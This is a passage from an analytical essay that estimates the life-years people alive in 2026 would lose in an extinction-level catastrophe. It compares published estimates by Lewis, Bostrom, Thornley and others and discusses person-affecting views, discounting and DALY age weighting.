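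Falling death rates increase the loss by a larger percentage if the catastrophe comes later. If death rates fell by 1% a year, a catastrophe in 2026 would cause the loss of an extra 35 billion life-years, an increase of 9%. The loss from a catastrophe in 2046 would rise by about 15%, from 220 billion to about 254 billion life-years, because most of the extra life-years would come after 2046, when many of today's people will be old.

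Nobody knows the date. If a catastrophe happens in the next 20 years and is equally likely at any time in that period, the expected loss is about 294 billion life-years, very close to the loss from a catastrophe exactly ten years away. Using today's figure of 372 billion for the whole period would overstate the loss by about 27%. Over 30 years, the expected loss falls to about 258 billion and the overstatement grows to 44%.

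### Thornley's calculation for the United States

*Calculating expected American life-years saved by averting a catastrophe in 2033*, a published spreadsheet by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, takes the other approach, starting from the people who will be alive on the later date. Thornley uses it to calculate how much of the benefit of preventing a catastrophe would go to Americans who were alive in 2023. The spreadsheet supports a cost-benefit case he made with Carl Shulman.

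It starts with a projection of the US population in 2033 by sex and five-year age group. It multiplies the number of people in each group by remaining life expectancy in 2019, using the figure for the middle age, such as 12 for the group aged 10 to 14. Combined into ten-year groups, the results are:

| Age in 2033 | Americans (millions) | Life-years (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | 41.7 | 3.11 |
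| 10–19 | 40.8 | 2.64 |
| 20–29 | 45.2 | 2.49 |
| 30–39 | 47.5 | 2.17 |
| 40–49 | 47.0 | 1.73 |
| 50–59 | 40.1 | 1.12 |
| 60–69 | 37.7 | 0.75 |
| 70–79 | 33.6 | 0.43 |
| 80–89 | 17.7 | 0.13 |
| 90–99 | 3.8 | 0.01 |
| **Total** | **355.0** | **14.58** |

The average is 41.1 years per person. Americans live longer than most people, but they are also older, so they have fewer years left on average than the world's population.

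Thornley then drops everyone under ten in 2033, since they would not have been born by 2023. That removes 12% of the people but 21.34% of the life-years, leaving 11.47 billion.

The spreadsheet has a few small inaccuracies. It leaves out people aged 100 and over because the population projection isn't detailed enough, but even 200,000 centenarians with two years left each would add only 0.003% to the total. It uses whole ages as the midpoints of age groups, such as 12 instead of 12.5 for ages 10 to 14, which makes the total about 1% too high. It also uses 2019 death rates, which make the total too low because they leave out later progress in medicine.

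Dropping the under-tens also doesn't remove people who move to the United States between 2023 and 2033. They were alive in 2023 but weren't Americans yet, so the 78.66% is slightly too high as a share for Americans alive in 2023. The world figure doesn't have this problem, because migration between countries doesn't change the world's population.

### The same calculation for the world

For the world, the calculation needs the survivors of today's population plus the children born in the meantime. INED's birth rate for 2026 implies about 133 million births a year. If births stay at that level and death rates stay at their 2026 values, the results are:

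| Year of catastrophe | Life-years lost by people alive in 2026 (billions) | Life-years lost by everyone alive at the time (billions) | Share lost by people alive in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 372 | 372 | 100% |
| 2036 | 292 | 384 | 76% |
| 2046 | 220 | 391 | 56% |
| 2056 | 157 | 394 | 40% |

The 76% for 2036 is close to Thornley's figure for the same ten-year gap. It is a little lower because children under ten would make up about 14% of the world's population by 2036, compared with 12% in the American projection.

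People born after 2026 would add more life-years than people alive today would use up before the catastrophe. The total lost by everyone alive at the time of the catastrophe would therefore rise slightly, while the total lost by people alive today would fall by more than half.

### Whom to count

The choice between the second and third columns depends on which person-affecting view one holds. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* (Lewis 2018) distinguishes two. One counts only people who exist now. Someone who holds it should care much more about near-term risks than about equal risks later, since some of the people who count will have died by then and their replacements matter little.

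The other view counts people who will exist anyway, including those not yet born. Gregory Lewis's example is a bomb with a timer set for 1,000 years. It would kill only people who don't exist today, but planting it still seems to harm them. On this view, a catastrophe a century from now is bad for everyone it kills, but the later generations it prevents from existing don't count.

Shulman objected that hardly anyone not yet conceived will exist "anyway". Small changes in what people do alter when couples conceive and which sperm reaches the egg. These effects spread, so almost any large action would eventually change the identity of everyone conceived after it.

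A safety programme that starts in 2026 might prevent a catastrophe in 2046. Without the programme, a child born in 2030 would die at 16. If the programme goes ahead, that child would probably never be conceived, and a different child, who might live to 80, would be born instead. The programme gives neither child extra years, because each exists in only one of the two futures. If only benefits to particular people count, the programme benefits only those who had already been conceived when it started, and the loss it prevents is about 220 billion life-years.

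Reaching 391 billion requires comparing populations instead of particular people. One could treat the child who lives to 80 as the counterpart of the one who would have died at 16, and count the difference. Shulman argued that the view would have to use population sizes or counterparts in place of individuals. That would make the bomb example work, but it gives up some of the original focus on particular people.

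Lewis agreed that this was a difficulty, but replied that counting only people alive now has its own problems. If each generation looks after only the people alive in its own time, all of them may end up worse off than if they had cooperated on precautions that take a long time to produce benefits. Lewis also thought that people with person-affecting sympathies would generally rather try to solve the identity problem than accept that a destructive act becomes less wrong if the delay is long enough, and that they would want to keep the ordinary belief that good town planning and limiting climate change matter.

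This reply gives a reason to want a wider view, but it doesn't say how to build one that still cares about particular people.

The narrower view is also inconsistent over time. In 2026, someone who holds it would value preventing a 2046 catastrophe at 220 billion life-years. In 2046, if the catastrophe were still preventable, they would value preventing it at 391 billion, because they would then also count the people born since 2026. They could therefore reject a precaution in 2026 and later wish they had taken it.

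The dispute matters more the later the catastrophe happens. In the next year or two, it makes almost no difference to the total. The wider count is about 30% higher than the narrower one in 2036, and two and a half times as high by 2056.

### Ageing and falling birth rates later in the century

Recent projections of future births differ a lot, which affects the wider count but not the figures for people alive today.

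The UN expects the world's population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. 红星新闻's *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平，人口峰值将提前至2056年* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports a projection by Jesús Fernández-Villaverde of the University of Pennsylvania and a colleague at Northwestern University that the population will peak at 9 billion in 2056. With constant births, the calculation above gives about 9.6 billion people in that year. The 600 million people missing from the lower projection would all be under 30, with about 65 years left on average, so using it would cut the wider count for 2056 from 394 billion to roughly 355 billion life-years. The loss for people alive in 2026 would still be 157 billion life-years.

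Fewer births also make the population older, which reduces the average number of years people have left, while longer lives increase it. IIASA's data sheet projects that the world's median age will rise from 30.9 in 2020 to 36.2 in 2050, but only to 33.0 when adjusted for longer lives. This means the median person in 2050, aged 36, would have as many years left as a 33-year-old had around 2020, which is about two years fewer than the median person had then. If the average for everyone alive falls by the same amount, it would be about 43 years in 2050, compared with 44.8 now.

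Lewis expected an ageing population to make preventing extinction somewhat, but not dramatically, less valuable per dollar at later dates. The fall in average life-years lost per person is consistent with this, but until mid-century, population growth could outweigh that fall and raise the total.

The average for 2100 is more of a guess. If death rates keep falling by 1% a year until then, a population of constant size and age structure would have about 44 years left per person. But the UN expects the population to be shrinking by then, which means fewer young people and a lower average. *Growing or shrinking?* (Global Issues, 2024) reports that the UN also projects people aged 65 and over will outnumber those under 18 by the late 2070s. The average would probably be in the low forties on the UN's projections, and could be below 40 if births fall as fast as Fernández-Villaverde expects.

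## Years lost per death in published estimates

Near-termist estimates of the value of reducing a risk count only people alive now or soon. Their figures for years lost per death, where given, range from 25 to 41. The highest, Thornley's 41 years per American, is the only one that adds up remaining life expectancy over every age. The others subtract an average age from life expectancy at birth, are based on one typical person, or use a round number. All are below the 44.8 years that a calculation over every age gives for the world in 2026.

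### Subtracting an age from life expectancy at birth

Lewis first subtracted a world mean age of 38 from a life expectancy of 70.5, which gives 32.5 years lost per person, or 247 billion life-years for the 7.6 billion people alive in 2018. Lewis called this step very naive, and it has three errors, all of which lower the estimate.

The world's mean age in 2018 was about 33, so 38 is five years too high. At the pace of recent decades, the mean age will reach 38 around the middle of the century. Life expectancy at birth was about 72.4, so 70.5 is about two years too low and close to what the UN's current estimates imply for 2012. The last error is the subtraction itself, which removes about another 5.3 years.

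Correcting all three gives 44.7 years per person and about 340 billion life-years. The per-person figure fits Carey and Rao's 44.2 years for 2020, when the pandemic had lowered life expectancy.

The correction multiplies Lewis's result by about 1.4, raising the expected number of life-years saved by a year of spending on risk reduction from about 330,000 to about 450,000. Some of the model's other assumptions can change the result more. Lewis notes that using different probability distributions for the inputs can change it by a factor of about two.

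Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, makes a similar subtraction but gets closer. He subtracts a median age of a little over 30 from a life expectancy of roughly 73 and rounds the result to 40. If the median is 31, the unrounded difference is 42.

His estimate is closer mainly because he subtracts the median age. The median is about three years below the mean, which offsets more than half of the subtraction error.

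| Cause of error (years per person) | Lewis | Bostrom |
|---|---|---|
| Age subtracted, compared with the true mean age | −5.0 | +3.3 |
| Life expectancy at birth too low | −1.9 | −0.8 |
| Life expectancy at birth used instead of expected age at death | −5.3 | −5.3 |
| Rounding | 0 | −2.0 |
| **Total error** | **−12.2** | **−4.8** |

Bostrom's remaining error, like Lewis's, makes his estimate too low, so 40 years is about 11% less than people alive today would lose. This hardly affects his main results, which concern lives of about 1,400 years.

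The estimate of years lost per death matters more in a side case where people who survive the arrival of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) would have 60 years left instead of 40. Bostrom finds that launching it would then raise average life expectancy if the chance of it killing everyone were below 33%. If people have 44.8 years to lose and survivors would still have 60 years left, the limit falls to 25%.

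### One death rate for every age

Bostrom also uses the 40-year average to work out how long it would be worth waiting before launching superintelligence. An appendix to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* converts it into a death rate of 1/40, or 2.5% a year, at every age. This rate gives the right average but greatly overstates how many people die early.

According to the same paper, 170,000 people die every day. That is about 0.75% of the world's population each year. A death rate of 2.5% would mean about 570,000 deaths a day. The real rate is lower because most people are at ages when few die, and their risk of dying rises steeply later in life.

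The constant rate does work well for estimating the share of life-years still at stake after a delay. At that rate, people alive today would lose about 78% as many life-years in a catastrophe ten years from now as in an immediate one. The full calculation gives almost the same share, 292 billion out of 372 billion.

But the constant rate exaggerates how many people would die during the wait. At that rate, 22% of today's population would die over ten years, compared with about 8% at 2026 death rates. Those deaths are the main drawback of waiting in Bostrom's model, so exaggerating them makes his recommended delays too short.

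Bostrom discusses the population's average remaining years of life later in the paper, but he doesn't use it to get his figure of 40 years. He writes that the gap between rich and poor countries is smaller on this measure than in life expectancy, because poor countries have younger populations, but that people in rich countries still have more years left on average.

Life expectancy is higher in Europe than in Africa, but each death would lose more years on average in Africa because its population is younger. Bostrom's shortcut, which subtracts median age from life expectancy at birth, gives 65 − 19.5 = 45.5 years for Africa and 80 − 43.1 = 36.9 years for Europe. The shortcut is rough, but its errors are too small to close a gap of almost nine years.

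### A typical 40-year-old

Economists usually value lives in money, so their models of AI risk often contain no figure for years lost per death. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) does include one, because it values the life of a 40-year-old who has 40 years left. It uses the US value of a statistical life, which is the money people will pay for small cuts in their risk of death, scaled up to one expected death prevented. The paper's main case gives no weight to future generations.

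Forty years is only about one year below Thornley's average for Americans. It would be almost five years too low for the world.

The number of years a person has left matters in Jones's model because the catastrophe happens at the end of a period, which is ten years long in the main case. By then the 40-year-old has 30 years left instead of 40, so Jones reduces the value of that person's life by a quarter. In the full calculation for the world's population, the reduction is about 22%. If the catastrophe is 20 years away, the longest period Jones considers, his method halves the value, while the full calculation reduces the life-years at stake by 41%.

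Jones's reduction is larger partly because he subtracts ten years from a total of 40. People alive today have an average of 44.8 years left. They would live 9.6 of those years in the first decade and 8.7 in the second, rather than a full ten in each, because some of them would die. His adjustment is therefore slightly too large for a catastrophe in ten years, and noticeably too large for one in 20.

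### Twenty-five QALYs per death

The lowest figure comes from the Causal Networks Model, which Alex Barry and Denise Melchin built as summer research fellows at the Centre for Effective Altruism to estimate the indirect effects of donations to different causes. *Causal Networks Model I* explains that the model takes extra funding in 2017 and calculates its effects in 2050. Barry and Melchin use QALYs to approximate value on some person-affecting views.

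In a comment on Lewis's post, Barry says that for extinction the model assumes a 2050 population of 9.8 billion and a loss of 25 QALYs per death, for a total of 245 billion. Barry notes that this is very close to Lewis's 247 billion. The agreement is a coincidence, because the model assumes more deaths than Lewis does and fewer years lost per death.

When they present the model's findings, Barry and Melchin multiply the same 25 QALYs by 7 billion people, which gives 175 billion QALYs. A figure based on the ages of a particular population would probably have differed between 7 billion people in 2017 and 9.8 billion in 2050. They don't explain in the findings or the comment where the 25 came from.

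Health adjustment can account for only part of the gap. People alive in 2050 would have about 43 years left on average, so ill health would have to remove 42% of that to leave 25 QALYs. Lewis gives a useful comparison for an adjustment of this size. Halving the total would mean giving everyone a disability weight of 0.5, which is roughly the weight for major depression or blindness. (A disability weight is the share of a healthy year that a condition takes away.)

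Ill health takes away much less than that. Applying the 2026 adjustment, which removes somewhere between 14% of the years and ten years, leaves 33 to 37 healthy years. Adjusting for health could give 25 years only if the starting figure were about as low as Lewis's 32.5.

Ageing can't explain the rest, because the 43-year figure already accounts for an older population in 2050. At 2026 death rates, people aged about 56 can expect to live another 25 years. Even if the 25 years are counted as healthy years, the typical person would have to be between about 44 and 51, but IIASA projects a median age of 36 in 2050.

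The figure of 25 years per death would be about right for people who were alive in 2017 and survived until 2050. They would have roughly 26 years left each, because they would all be at least 33 by then. But there would be only about 5 billion of them, so multiplying 25 years by 9.8 billion people would be a mistake.

Alternatively, the 25 may count only years before 2050, since Barry and Melchin compare causes by the QALYs they save before that date. If everyone had died in 2017, each person would have lost about 28 years by 2050, or around 25 in good health. But the model's extinction risk covers the whole period, and people alive in 2017 would lose only about 13 years each before 2050 if the catastrophe came at a random date in that period.

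The 25 may have been a guess. In the comment, Barry says they made up the figure for another input, the cost of reducing the risk, and used it because it sounded reasonable.

### Life-years that include future people

Some estimates of life-years lost include people who haven't been born yet, so dividing the total by the number of deaths doesn't give the years lost by each person who dies.

A commenter on Lewis's post quotes an estimate of this type by Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), who studied extinction risks from biotechnology. To leave out distant generations, they discount future life-years by 1% to 5% a year, which also gives less weight to the later years of people alive today.

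If a population would otherwise stay the same size indefinitely, then with a discount rate of r, the loss per person alive today is

∫₀^∞ e^(−rt) dt = 1/r.

The loss per death is 20 discounted years at a 5% discount rate and 100 at 1%. People already alive would live about 16 of the 20 years at 5%, but only about 34 of the 100 at 1%, and future people would live the rest. Both figures are below the undiscounted 44.8 because discounting also shrinks the later years of people alive now. Discounting therefore can't reproduce a count of present people's life-years, even though a high rate gives those people most of the weight.

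The research organisation Rethink Priorities has a 2026 model for dividing donations between causes. Its *Methodology* separates life-years saved from life-years "enabled", which are those lived by people born later. Users can exclude future people by giving the enabled years no weight.

Some of the moral views in the model count effects only for about the next 100 years, but even that period includes years lived by people not yet born. A population that stayed at 8.3 billion would live 830 billion life-years in that time, or 100 for each person alive today. People alive today would live fewer than 45 of those 100, and people born later would live the rest.

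Without a limit, future people account for most of the total. In a worked example in Rethink Priorities' *How the Donor Compass model works*, funds that reduce extinction risk have effects of around 10³² life-years in the period beyond 500 years from now. The example also gives later periods less weight, counting the first five years in full, the next five at 95%, the following ten at 85%, and years 20 to 100 at 70%. Applied only to people alive in 2026, these weights would reduce the average loss from 44.8 years to about 35.

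*Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* (2025) counts future generations equally in its main case. It estimates the benefit of halving all non-natural catastrophic risks over the next century, including consequences over a period on the order of a million years. Its life-year totals are therefore not comparable with Lewis's.

### Estimates that count only lives

Other estimates don't convert deaths into years. In a comment on Lewis's post, Barry mentions one by the Oxford Prioritisation Project, which asked how much a donation would have to reduce extinction risk to do as much good as giving the money to the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that funds bed nets. The project counted only lives saved. Barry thought this probably biased the comparison against the charity, because it mostly saves children, who have more years to lose than the average person.

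Another commenter multiplies the reduction in risk by 8 billion lives. Multiplying the result again by 44.8 would turn it into life-years.

Matheny (2007), in a passage quoted in the same discussion, argues that standard values of a statistical life would justify far more spending on asteroid defence, even if humanity were going to die out within a generation anyway. If the calculation gives every death the same value, the ages of the people who die don't affect the result.

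Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, measure the loss as future welfare. They calculate how much a planner acting for all of humanity would pay to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. Their result depends on how much people value consumption and survival, so it doesn't directly give the number of years lost per death.

### How the figures compare

The table compares each estimate with the full calculation for the population it covers. The Causal Networks Model uses QALYs, so the table compares its estimate with healthy years.

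| Source | Population | Years per death | Method | Full calculation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barry and Melchin, findings | 7 billion, 2017 | 25 QALYs | Unexplained input | 35–38 healthy years | 66–71% |
| Barry's comment on Lewis | 9.8 billion, 2050 | 25 QALYs | Unexplained input | 33–37 healthy years | 68–76% |
| Lewis | 7.6 billion, 2018 | 32.5 | Life expectancy at birth minus mean age | 44.7 | 73% |
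| Bostrom | People alive now, no total given | 40 | Life expectancy at birth minus median age, rounded | 44.8 | 89% |
| Jones | Typical American | 40 | One 40-year-old | 41.1 | 97% |
| Thornley | 355 million Americans, 2033 | 41.1 | Sum over all ages | 41.1 | 100% |

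## Counting years at some ages for more than others

The total of 372 billion life-years counts a year lived at 85 the same as a year lived at 25, and a year that starts tomorrow the same as one that starts in 2090. Health researchers have often dropped both assumptions. Weighting years by age, as the Global Burden of Disease study once did, changes the average loss per person by less than two years. Discounting later years at 3% a year, as the study also once did, cuts the average roughly in half, to 23 years. Giving less weight to deaths in early childhood usually lowers the total by a few percent.

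### Weighting years, discounting years and weighting deaths

Age weighting, discounting and the weighting of deaths are easy to confuse because all three make some people's losses count for more than others'. You can tell them apart by following a single year of life, such as the year a person lives at age 30.

An age weight depends only on the person's age in the year being counted. With the standard weights, the year at age 30 counts as 1.5 years, whether the person is now 5 or 29. Discounting depends on how far away the year is. At 3% a year, the year at 30 counts as 0.47 of a year for the five-year-old, who won't reach it for 25 years, and as 0.97 for the 29-year-old. A weight on deaths depends on the age at which someone dies. If deaths at age 5 count for half and deaths at 29 count in full, every year the five-year-old loses counts for half as much as it would for the 29-year-old, including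 the year at 30.

The standard age weights apply to years of life rather than to deaths, and they are close to zero in infancy. A child who dies at two still loses more weighted years than someone who dies at 30, because the child also loses all the heavily weighted years of early adulthood. Von der Lippe and colleagues describe age weighting as giving greater weight to deaths at younger ages, which is often the result but isn't how the method works.

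The choice of life table can unintentionally weight deaths by age. *Disability Adjusted Life Years (DALYs) for Decision-Making* (Fox-Rushby, 2002) reviews the economist Alan Williams's argument that a table with ideal death rates gives extra weight to people in places with higher death rates, and the most to the old. The burden-of-disease reference table has this effect on the extinction figures. It counts 1.2 times as many years lost for a death at 20 as the world's 2026 table does, and 1.5 times as many for a death at 80.

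### The formula for weighted years

Murray (1994), in *Quantifying the burden of disease*, set out the assumptions behind the DALY, including age weights and a 3% discount rate. The weight on a year lived at age x is

W(x) = C × x × e^(−βx),

with β = 0.04 and C = 0.1658. (The first version had a slightly smaller C, and 0.1658 dates from a revision in 1996.) The weight is zero at birth and rises to 1 at about eight and a half. It peaks where its slope, C × e^(−βx) × (1 − βx), is zero, which is at x = 1/β = 25. There it is 1.52. It falls back to 1 at about 55 and to 0.54 at 80. Ten extra years for a ten-year-old therefore count as 13.4 weighted years, and ten extra years for a 50-year-old as 10.1.

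β sets the shape of the curve. According to Fox-Rushby, Murray's group settled on it by consulting public health experts in rounds and informally polling an advisory board. Murray thought that only values between 0.03 and 0.04 gave a reasonable pattern, which puts the peak somewhere between 25 and 33.

The developers chose C, which has no ethical meaning, so that the world's total burden of disease would be the same with or without age weights.

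To find the years of life lost (YLL) from a death at age a, add up the weights on all the years the person would have lived. With L years left and a discount rate of r,

YLL(a) = ∫ W(x) × e^(−r(x − a)) dx, from x = a to x = a + L.

Both exponentials contain x, so they combine into one with the rate k = r + β. The integral of x × e^(−kx) is −e^(−kx) × (1 + kx) / k², which gives

YLL(a) = (C × e^(ra) / k²) × [e^(−ka) × (1 + ka) − e^(−k(a + L)) × (1 + k(a + L))].

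A 30-year-old has 48 years left in the 2026 world table. With r = 0.03 and k = 0.07, the loss is 33.84 × 2.46 × (0.3796 − 0.0275), or about 29.3 years.

Setting r to zero leaves the age weights alone. Leaving out the age weights but keeping the discount gives a much simpler formula:

YLL = (1 − e^(−rL)) / r.

*The Global Burden of Disease concept*, a chapter of guidance from the World Health Organization, includes a switch, K, which is 1 for full age weights and 0 for none. Its worked example sets K to 0, so it shows the effect of discounting alone. In 21 African countries with high death rates, diarrhoea killed about 185,000 boys under five, at an average age of one. Each had 79.1 years left under the standard life table of the time. Their deaths add up to 14.6 million years of life lost without discounting, or 5.6 million with a discount rate of 3% a year.

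### Four averages for 2026

Here is what a death at various ages costs under each version, using the 2026 world life table:

| Age at death | No adjustment | 3% discount only | Age weights only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 74.0 | 29.7 | 83.3 | 34.5 |
| 30 | 48.0 | 25.4 | 49.8 | 29.3 |
| 60 | 21.7 | 15.9 | 15.1 | 11.4 |
| 80 | 8.5 | 7.5 | 4.1 | 3.6 |

Applying the same formulas to each of Visic's five-year age groups, and adding up the results, gives the loss for everyone alive:

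| Version | Years per person | Total (billions) | Share of total held by under-20s |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 44.8 | 372 | 48% |
| 3% discount only | 23.1 | 191 | 40% |
| Age weights only | 46.5 | 386 | 53% |
| Both | 25.3 | 210 | 46% |

Discounting has such a large effect because most of the years at stake are decades away. At a 3% discount rate, for someone with 45 years left, next year counts almost in full, but the last year counts for only 0.26 of a year. At that rate, nobody can lose more than 1/0.03 = 33.3 discounted years, however long they would have lived. A newborn has about two and a half times as many years left as a 50-year-old, but only one and a half times as many discounted years.

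Age weighting changes how the loss is distributed across ages but leaves the total almost unchanged. Each year lived between the ages of about 8 and 55 counts as more than one year, and each year outside that range counts as less. The weights increase the loss for people up to about age 33, because enough of their remaining years fall within that range. The loss for people under 20 rises from 178 billion to 204 billion life-years, while the loss for people aged 65 and over falls from 10.7 billion to 6.0 billion and the loss for everyone in between falls by about 8 billion.

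Even the small increase from 44.8 to 46.5 is mostly an artefact of the formula, which assumes that everyone of a given age would die at the average age for that group. Real deaths are spread over many ages, and years lived past 80 have low weights, so people who live longer than average gain fewer weighted years than people who die early lose. Spreading deaths out as the life table does lowers the age-weighted average to about 45, the same as with no weights, and lowers the two discounted averages by a little under a year each.

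Age weights raise the loss for people up to about 33 without discounting and up to about 40 with it, because discounting shrinks the distant years of old age, which have low weights. Fox-Rushby credits Jan Barendregt and colleagues with a similar finding in 1996, that combining age weights with discounting added value at ages 27 to 38. The combination also moves the greatest loss from infancy to about age ten, since a newborn has to wait longer for the heavily weighted years.

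Because C is arbitrary, comparisons between deaths are more meaningful than the weighted totals. With no adjustment, the average death in an extinction loses 61% as many life-years as the death of a two-year-old. The figure is 56% with age weights alone and 78% with discounting alone. Discounting therefore greatly reduces the total loss from extinction, but increases the average loss per death relative to the loss from a young child's death.

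### Whether to discount years within a lifetime

The discount rate greatly affects the estimate. *Quality-Adjusted and Disability-Adjusted Life Years (QALYs and DALYs)*, the guide to the calculations, gives 1.5% to 5% as the usual range in national guidelines for health outcomes. For the world's population in 2026, a rate of 1.5% gives an average of about 30 years lost per person, and 5% gives about 16.

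Fox-Rushby describes Murray's reasons for choosing a 3% discount rate, and several of them don't apply well to this calculation. One was that each person has about a 1% chance of dying in any year, which makes future years uncertain. But remaining life expectancy already accounts for that chance, so discounting for it would count it twice.

Another reason was a paradox about eradicating diseases. With no discount rate, eradicating a disease that would otherwise go on forever saves an infinite number of healthy years, so a society should spend everything it has on eradication. A count of people alive today doesn't have this problem, because the 372 billion life-years are finite and nearly all of them would be over within a century.

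Murray also mentioned the chance of a cataclysm wiping out humanity, but considered it much smaller than 1% a year. That chance is a legitimate reason to discount future years even in this calculation, because someone who escapes an AI catastrophe in 2030 might still die in another one in 2050. Anyone who thinks such risks are high should count fewer years as saved, although it would be clearer to include the later risk directly than to fold it into a general discount rate.

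That leaves two value judgments: the plain preference for having good things sooner, and the idea that each extra year of life adds less than the one before. Anand and Hanson, in their 1997 critique *Disability-Adjusted Life Years*, found the implications of discounting unacceptable because it values the same life or the same illness differently depending on when it occurs.

Economists have a more technical reason to discount health. If they discount money but not health, a programme looks better the longer it is postponed, because its discounted cost falls while its benefit stays the same. This is known as the Keeler-Cretin paradox. The argument is weaker for a precaution with a deadline, because a delayed precaution may come too late to prevent anything.

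In its 2021 advice on cost-effectiveness, the World Health Organization recommends showing results both with health benefits discounted at 3% and with no discount. For extinction, that means reporting a loss of 23 years per person with the discount and 45 without it. Anyone who reports only the lower figure should check that whatever it is compared with is discounted at the same rate.

Discounting also changes how the date and the life table affect the total. Without discounting, people alive today would lose 78% as many life-years in a catastrophe in 2036 as in one now. With discounting back to 2026, they would lose about 63% as many. Switching from the world life table to the burden-of-disease reference table adds nearly a quarter to the undiscounted total but only about 11% to the discounted one, because the extra years all come at the end of life.

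### The case for age weights

Murray's main argument was that young and middle-aged adults look after other people. Someone between 20 and 50 is more likely to have young children or elderly parents who depend on them, so their illness or death does harm beyond the loss of their own years of life. A second, economic argument was that measures of productivity such as wages also rise and then fall with age.

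Murray also drew on some survey evidence. He used the views of 116 managers of tuberculosis programmes in developing countries, who had attended a training course over five years, and later cited a study in which students and elderly people both thought it more important to be healthy at some ages than at others. *The Global Burden of Disease concept* refers to a broad preference for years lived in young adulthood, but notes that not all studies find it and that estimates of its size vary.

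Murray and his colleague Arnab Acharya answered the charge that the weights were unfair by arguing that everyone can expect to live through every age. Weighting by income or sex would favour some people throughout their lives, whereas giving more weight to the years from 8 to 55 favours everybody for part of their life.

The argument about dependants is much weaker when everyone dies. When a mother dies of tuberculosis, her surviving children suffer too, and a count of her own lost years leaves that out. If a catastrophe kills the whole family, no children are left to suffer from her absence, and the years they would have lived with her help are already in the total. Giving her years extra weight for that help would count part of its benefit twice.

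### Objections to them

Anand and Hanson argued that a year of life should have the same value whatever the age of the person living it. They also thought Murray had no principled reason to stop at age. If social roles justify weighting years by age, they would seem to justify weighting them by occupation or income too, which hardly anyone would accept. The philosopher Dan Brock replied that there is a good reason to stop at age, since everyone moves through all the ages. He objected to age weights for a different reason, arguing that health care goes to a patient for the patient's own sake, so the number of people who depend on that patient shouldn't affect their claim to it.

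Researchers also doubted that the surveys measured the right thing. Anand and Hanson wanted to know what the tuberculosis managers had been asked. The managers might have given less weight to old age because old people are more often ill, which the DALY already adjusts for separately. They might also have been thinking of earnings. In either case, the weights would not show how much people value time at different ages for its own sake.

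Tsuchiya (1999), in *Age-related preferences and age weighting health benefits*, reviewed nine surveys of the general public, six of which measured how strong people's age-related preferences were. The surveys gave good initial evidence that people support some kind of age weighting, but only weak evidence for any particular set of weights.

People can favour the young for different reasons. Tsuchiya, Dolan and Shaw, in *Measuring people's preferences regarding ageism in health*, distinguish three: the young have more years to gain, adults of working age are more productive, and people who have not yet had a normal span of life have a stronger claim. Remaining life expectancy already accounts for the extra years the young have to gain. The claim to a normal span depends on how long someone has already lived, which Murray's weights on years don't measure. Only the preference for productive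 ages supports a curve like Murray's, so a survey in which people would rather save a 30-year-old than a 60-year-old is not, by itself, evidence for it.

Later studies have tried to separate these reasons or to measure the weights in finer detail. *A person trade-off study to estimate age-related weights for health gains* asked 2,500 people from consumer panels how many people in one group would have to benefit to match a benefit to a given number in another, a method called person trade-off. *The Role of Perceived Utility of Full Health in Age Weighting* used the same method with 500 Dutch adults to separate a preference based purely on age from the belief that "full health" means less for an old person than for a young one.

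Age weights make a year of childhood illness count for less, but they make a young child's death count for more, because the child loses all of the heavily weighted years from 20 to 50. At 2026 death rates and with a 3% discount, adding age weights raises the loss from a death at two from 29.7 years to 34.5. A common objection to the weights is mistaken about this. *Burden of disease in Thailand* rejected them on the grounds that children and old people should not count for less than adults. But it kept the 3% discount, which is what makes a child's death count for so much less than its full 74 years.

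### Why the study dropped both

Fox-Rushby describes a World Bank review of 19 national studies in the 1990s, which found that five left out age weights and five did not discount future years. Barendregt and colleagues had already called for the standard DALY to drop age weights, and Williams suggested making them optional. The World Health Organization kept them in its standard figures for a time but began to publish versions without them.

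The Global Burden of Disease study removed both adjustments in its 2010 round, and the World Health Organization followed. According to von der Lippe and colleagues, the change was meant to make DALYs simpler to calculate and interpret. A DALY from an early death is now one year of life lost under the reference table. *Quality-Adjusted and Disability-Adjusted Life Years (QALYs and DALYs)* notes that analysts doing economic evaluations now rarely use age weights but still often discount.

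Older disease figures aren't directly comparable with the unadjusted loss from extinction. In the 1990s, the death of a two-year-old counted for about 35 DALYs, but it counts for about 87 under the current method. Comparing a child health programme's old cost per DALY with the unadjusted loss from extinction would therefore make the programme look about two and a half times less cost-effective than it does under the current method.

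### What a newborn loses

Murray's weights raise the loss from a young child's death, with or without discounting. But many people think a newborn loses less by dying than a 20-year-old does, terrible as the death is for the newborn's parents. Whether they are right depends on what makes death bad for the person who dies.

On the deprivation account, death is bad for someone because it takes away the good life they would otherwise have had. A newborn has the most life ahead, or very nearly the most, so an early death is worst for the person who dies, and the natural way to measure the loss is to add up life-years without weighting them by age.

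Broome (2022), in *How to value a person's life*, defends a similar view. He suggests that the value of extending a life is the total wellbeing in the added years. He calls the underlying theory "intrapersonal utilitarianism". He can't prove it, but he treats it as the default and would want a good reason to give it up. In other theories, the shape of a life matters. A life that gets better might be worth more than one that gets worse, even with the same total wellbeing, or the end of a life might count for more than the middle. Broome knows of few theoretical arguments that settle the question, and thinks the answer depends mostly on intuition.

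The philosopher Jeff McMahan gave such a reason in *The Ethics of Killing* (2002). He thinks a person's stake in their future depends on how closely they are connected to it psychologically, through memories, plans, beliefs and character. A 20-year-old has plans for the years ahead and will remember being 20, while a newborn can't imagine its future and will remember nothing of its present. McMahan's time-relative interest account therefore discounts the good things a person loses by dying, and the discount is larger the weaker these connections are at the time of death. The newborn would lose more years than the 20-year-old, but it has a weaker interest in them now, so its death may be less bad for it.

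Unlike Murray's formula, which weights years, McMahan's account weights deaths. Under Murray's formula, the year at 30 counts as 1.5 years whether an infant or an adult loses it. On McMahan's account, the same year counts for less if an infant loses it.

### Grading early deaths, and Greaves's criticism

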